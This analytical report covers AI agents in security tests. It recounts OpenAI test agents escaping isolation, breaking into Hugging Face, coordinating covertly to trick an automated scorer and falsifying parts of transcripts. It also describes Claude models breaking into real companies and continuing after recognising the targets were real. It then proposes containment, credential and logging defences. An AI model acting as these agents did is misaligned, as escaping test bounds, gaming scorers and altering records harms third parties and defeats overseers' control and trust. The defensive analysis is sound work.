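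The tests measured how well the models could hack, not how good the developers' defences were, and nobody had asked the agents to look for weights. But they show that an agent can go outside the boundary of an exercise without a human deciding that it should. This matters for weights because OpenAI now plans to use agents to test its own security.

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can write a working exploit for a software flaw. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could measure the models' full abilities and choose suitable safeguards. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

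OpenAI had put the agents in an isolated environment with no direct internet access. They got out through an unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied software packages, then entered Hugging Face using exposed credentials and flaws in its systems.

In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service. They gained administrator-level access to a group of machines, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took private data, including a 731-megabyte file from another organisation's hacking benchmark. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to controlling machines in several parts of the network.

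Neither company mentions the agents copying a customer's private model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, but that does not rule out someone reading private ones. When Hugging Face published the notice, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

OpenAI (2026) first explained the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR took no payment for the investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version.

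### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the break-in and began containing it before anyone at OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5–6 | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken over its package service, and rebuilds it |
| 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face and take data |
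| 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by unidentified AI agents |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents inside its own network and start stopping the tests |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face break-in |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

In its first announcement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. According to the later technical report, however, the alert on 19 July came six days after the agents had taken Hugging Face's data, and it concerned different activity. OpenAI linked the agents to the Hugging Face incident when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two of them.

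OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Defenders who expect strange behaviour from a test can easily dismiss a real problem as part of it.

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI stopped running the research model, locked down its weights and began changing their encryption keys. It also restricted outgoing connections from its research systems and added a second layer of network isolation around risky tests. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI paused some training for two weeks.

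OpenAI also expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

### The agents inside OpenAI's own network

The part of the incident closest to a theft of weights happened at OpenAI itself. On 19 July, agents in a separate run gained administrator control of a group of machines and read 956 of the company's stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. The agents also created connections that could have exposed part of OpenAI's internal research systems to the internet.

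The test was supposed to keep the agents away from OpenAI's systems, but they obtained hundreds of the company's secrets. OpenAI does not say whether any of those secrets could have given access to stored model weights. It reports no effect on customer data, and nothing in its account suggests that the agents took weights.

On the same day, agents running on a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator control. The earlier agents had stolen the main key six days before. This is unusually clear evidence of the danger of residual access, because OpenAI traced the keys and code to its own earlier tests, whereas nobody could be certain that a tester had left the web shell CISA found.

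### Anthropic's disclosures

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude broke into real organisations. All three involved test environments run by the red-teaming company Irregular.

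Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Claude had to find a hidden piece of text on another machine, and its instructions set no limits on where it could look.

In the most serious case, a made-up company in the exercise had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the systems as real but carried on.

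In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software repository. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's network. In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

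Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. It told Irregular and tried to reach the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins, the earliest of which dated from April. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its first search had missed a set of records, which the company found in August while preparing material for METR.

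In a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorised actions online. The institute reported the incident on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Anthropic's explanation changed over the summer. In July it described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. The later post blamed poor operational security but also the models, which had reasoned their way to a convenient conclusion and been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The second explanation fits Opus 4.7's behaviour better, because correcting its mistaken belief about the internet did not make it stop.

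Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* adds that Anthropic planned new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

Anthropic ran these tests on machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems, so Claude had no direct path to Anthropic's weights, though it could still harm outsiders. OpenAI's research network was less well separated, which is why a similar test put the company's secrets at risk.

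### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 2 August, it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Commission lists hacking and loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address.

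Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents, but its AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews, as cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In its requests to developers, the Commission asks, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that a spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

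The main legal dispute is whether the Act applies, because it exempts research. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers testing, and both companies were testing models when the incidents happened. Bloomberg's sources argued instead that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The exemption seems easier to claim for OpenAI's research model, which it never meant to release, than for GPT-5.6, which it sold to customers. But OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5.6 with fewer safeguards than the one it sold, so it could argue that this version was research too. If the lawyers are right, the Act might not cover an agent's test of a developer's network either. The developer would then need to set strict limits itself rather than rely on the Commission to require them.

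### Setting limits that an agent can't ignore

OpenAI is developing tools that regularly use its own models to attack its research systems, and is working towards agents that do so continuously. An agent might find weaknesses soon after a network change creates them, whereas with yearly tests they could stay open for months. But the agent would need permission to attack the systems that protect the weights.

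The incidents are strong evidence against relying on written instructions to keep an agent within scope. Anthropic incorrectly told Claude that it had no internet access, so real targets looked like part of the exercise. A correct list of permitted targets would have helped, but Opus 4.7 continued even after recognising that its target was real. The network should therefore block every connection except those to approved machines.

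OpenAI restricted the network, but the agents broke through. Containing an agent is harder in a penetration test because the agent is supposed to attack the barriers around the weights. If those barriers are also the limit of the test, a successful attack takes the agent outside it. The developer needs another barrier outside the ones it is testing, on equipment that the agent has no permission to attack.

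In the earlier example of a one-terabyte model, the developer allowed one gigabyte of data to leave each day. An agent testing that cap could work behind a second device that cuts the connection after two gigabytes, enough data to show that the cap has failed. If the agent sent real weights by mistake, it could release only 0.2% of the file, or 1.6% of the 125-gigabyte compact version.

The cut-off has to be automatic because agents work quickly. OpenAI's new monitoring aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting a serious problem. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. In that hour, an agent with an open one-gigabit-per-second connection could send out 450 gigabytes, more than three times the size of the compact version.

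If a developer is well protected, the agent's task may also be impossible. OpenAI's tests included 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join these discussions the longer they worked. An agent told to reach weights that it can't reach might likewise start looking outside the approved network. The control group can reduce this risk by limiting the agent's working time and accepting "no route found" as a successful result.

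### Credentials, records and the agent's supplier

OpenAI had given many of its test runs a shared credential for the package service. Sharing a credential makes it difficult to tell agents apart and lets one careless agent endanger the rest. It is safer to keep the credential in a separate program that checks each request and carries it out for the agent. The agent can then use the service without being able to copy the credential or post it elsewhere.

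If agents need to hold credentials themselves, the developer can set the credentials to expire automatically. In a 12-week test, a password stolen at a random time works for another six weeks on average if it lasts until the end of the test, and for half an hour if the developer replaces it every hour. But short expiry times don't help if the agent steals the key that creates new credentials, as happened at OpenAI.

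Data captured in a security test needs its own locked store, which an agent can write to but other agents can't read. OpenAI's agents put stolen credentials on their shared message system and moved some of Hugging Face's private data to public pages. They also used an outsider's account as temporary storage. In a test aimed at model weights, the same behaviour could make a temporary copy of the weights public.

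If an agent's model runs on its supplier's machines, the files and command results it reads must be sent there, so the supplier may see much of what the agent finds. A developer that used a competitor's model to test its own security could therefore send the competitor a detailed account of its weaknesses. A testing firm might use such a model without the developer realising, so the contract should name the model, the company running it and anyone who can read or keep the records.

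A large AI developer can avoid the problem by running its own model on its own machines. Others can use an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Hugging Face did this when it analysed more than 17,000 events from the break-in. It had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Because Hugging Face ran the open-weight model itself, the stolen credentials in the logs also didn't reach an outside supplier. However, the best open-weight model may be worse at attacking systems than the best commercial one.

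The developer should also keep test records out of its training data. A model trained on records of a successful attack might learn the route, and users could later extract it. OpenAI found that the research model's tendency to probe its surroundings had grown during training, which sometimes rewarded agents for probing. This is evidence that models can learn an attacking style, though OpenAI did not test whether they remember a particular company's network.

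### Checking an agent's clean-up

The control group's own search for what the agent left behind should use records that the agent can't edit. OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and rebuilt the affected group of machines. A search limited to the agents' official working folders would have missed most of this.

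Agents may leave some material where the developer can't control it. OpenAI found that its agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the Hugging Face incident, as well as public websites for sharing text and capturing screenshots. The developer can ask those services to delete the material, but it can't search their backups or know whether a stranger has already downloaded it, so blocking such sites from the start is much more reliable.

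Each new run should start on freshly built machines, with none of the storage that earlier agents could write to. Before the run begins, the control group can place a harmless marker in the old storage and check that the new agent can't read it. This would have addressed the weakness that let OpenAI's later agents find the earlier agents' keys. The developer also needs to replace any key an agent could have read, because a stolen key will still work on a clean machine.

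### Where agents could be safer than people

One advantage of agents over human testers is that the developer can record every command they run and often much of their written reasoning. These records let Anthropic go back through more than 141,000 runs and find break-ins that the victims hadn't noticed. Nobody could search a human red team's work as thoroughly unless the testers had recorded everything.

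Complete records are useful only if they are accurate and someone reads them. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not change the logs its monitors received. A developer can rely less on such assessments by recording commands and network traffic outside the agent's machine. It still has to read those records promptly, which Anthropic did not do for the January incident.

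A developer can end an agent's access on schedule and delete its working memory at the same time. Unlike a human tester, an agent keeps nothing from a test if the developer deletes every record of the test and has not used them for training. The developer would still need to keep a report for the people making repairs, but could control that report much more tightly.

Using agents may also reduce the number of people who see the target. If each tester has a 0.5% chance of being dishonest, the illustrative figure used earlier, replacing a team of six with two people supervising agents would cut the chance of including a dishonest person from about 3% to about 1%. This benefit disappears if the supplier's engineers can read the same records, and each supervisor could do more damage with hundreds of agents than with a single laptop.
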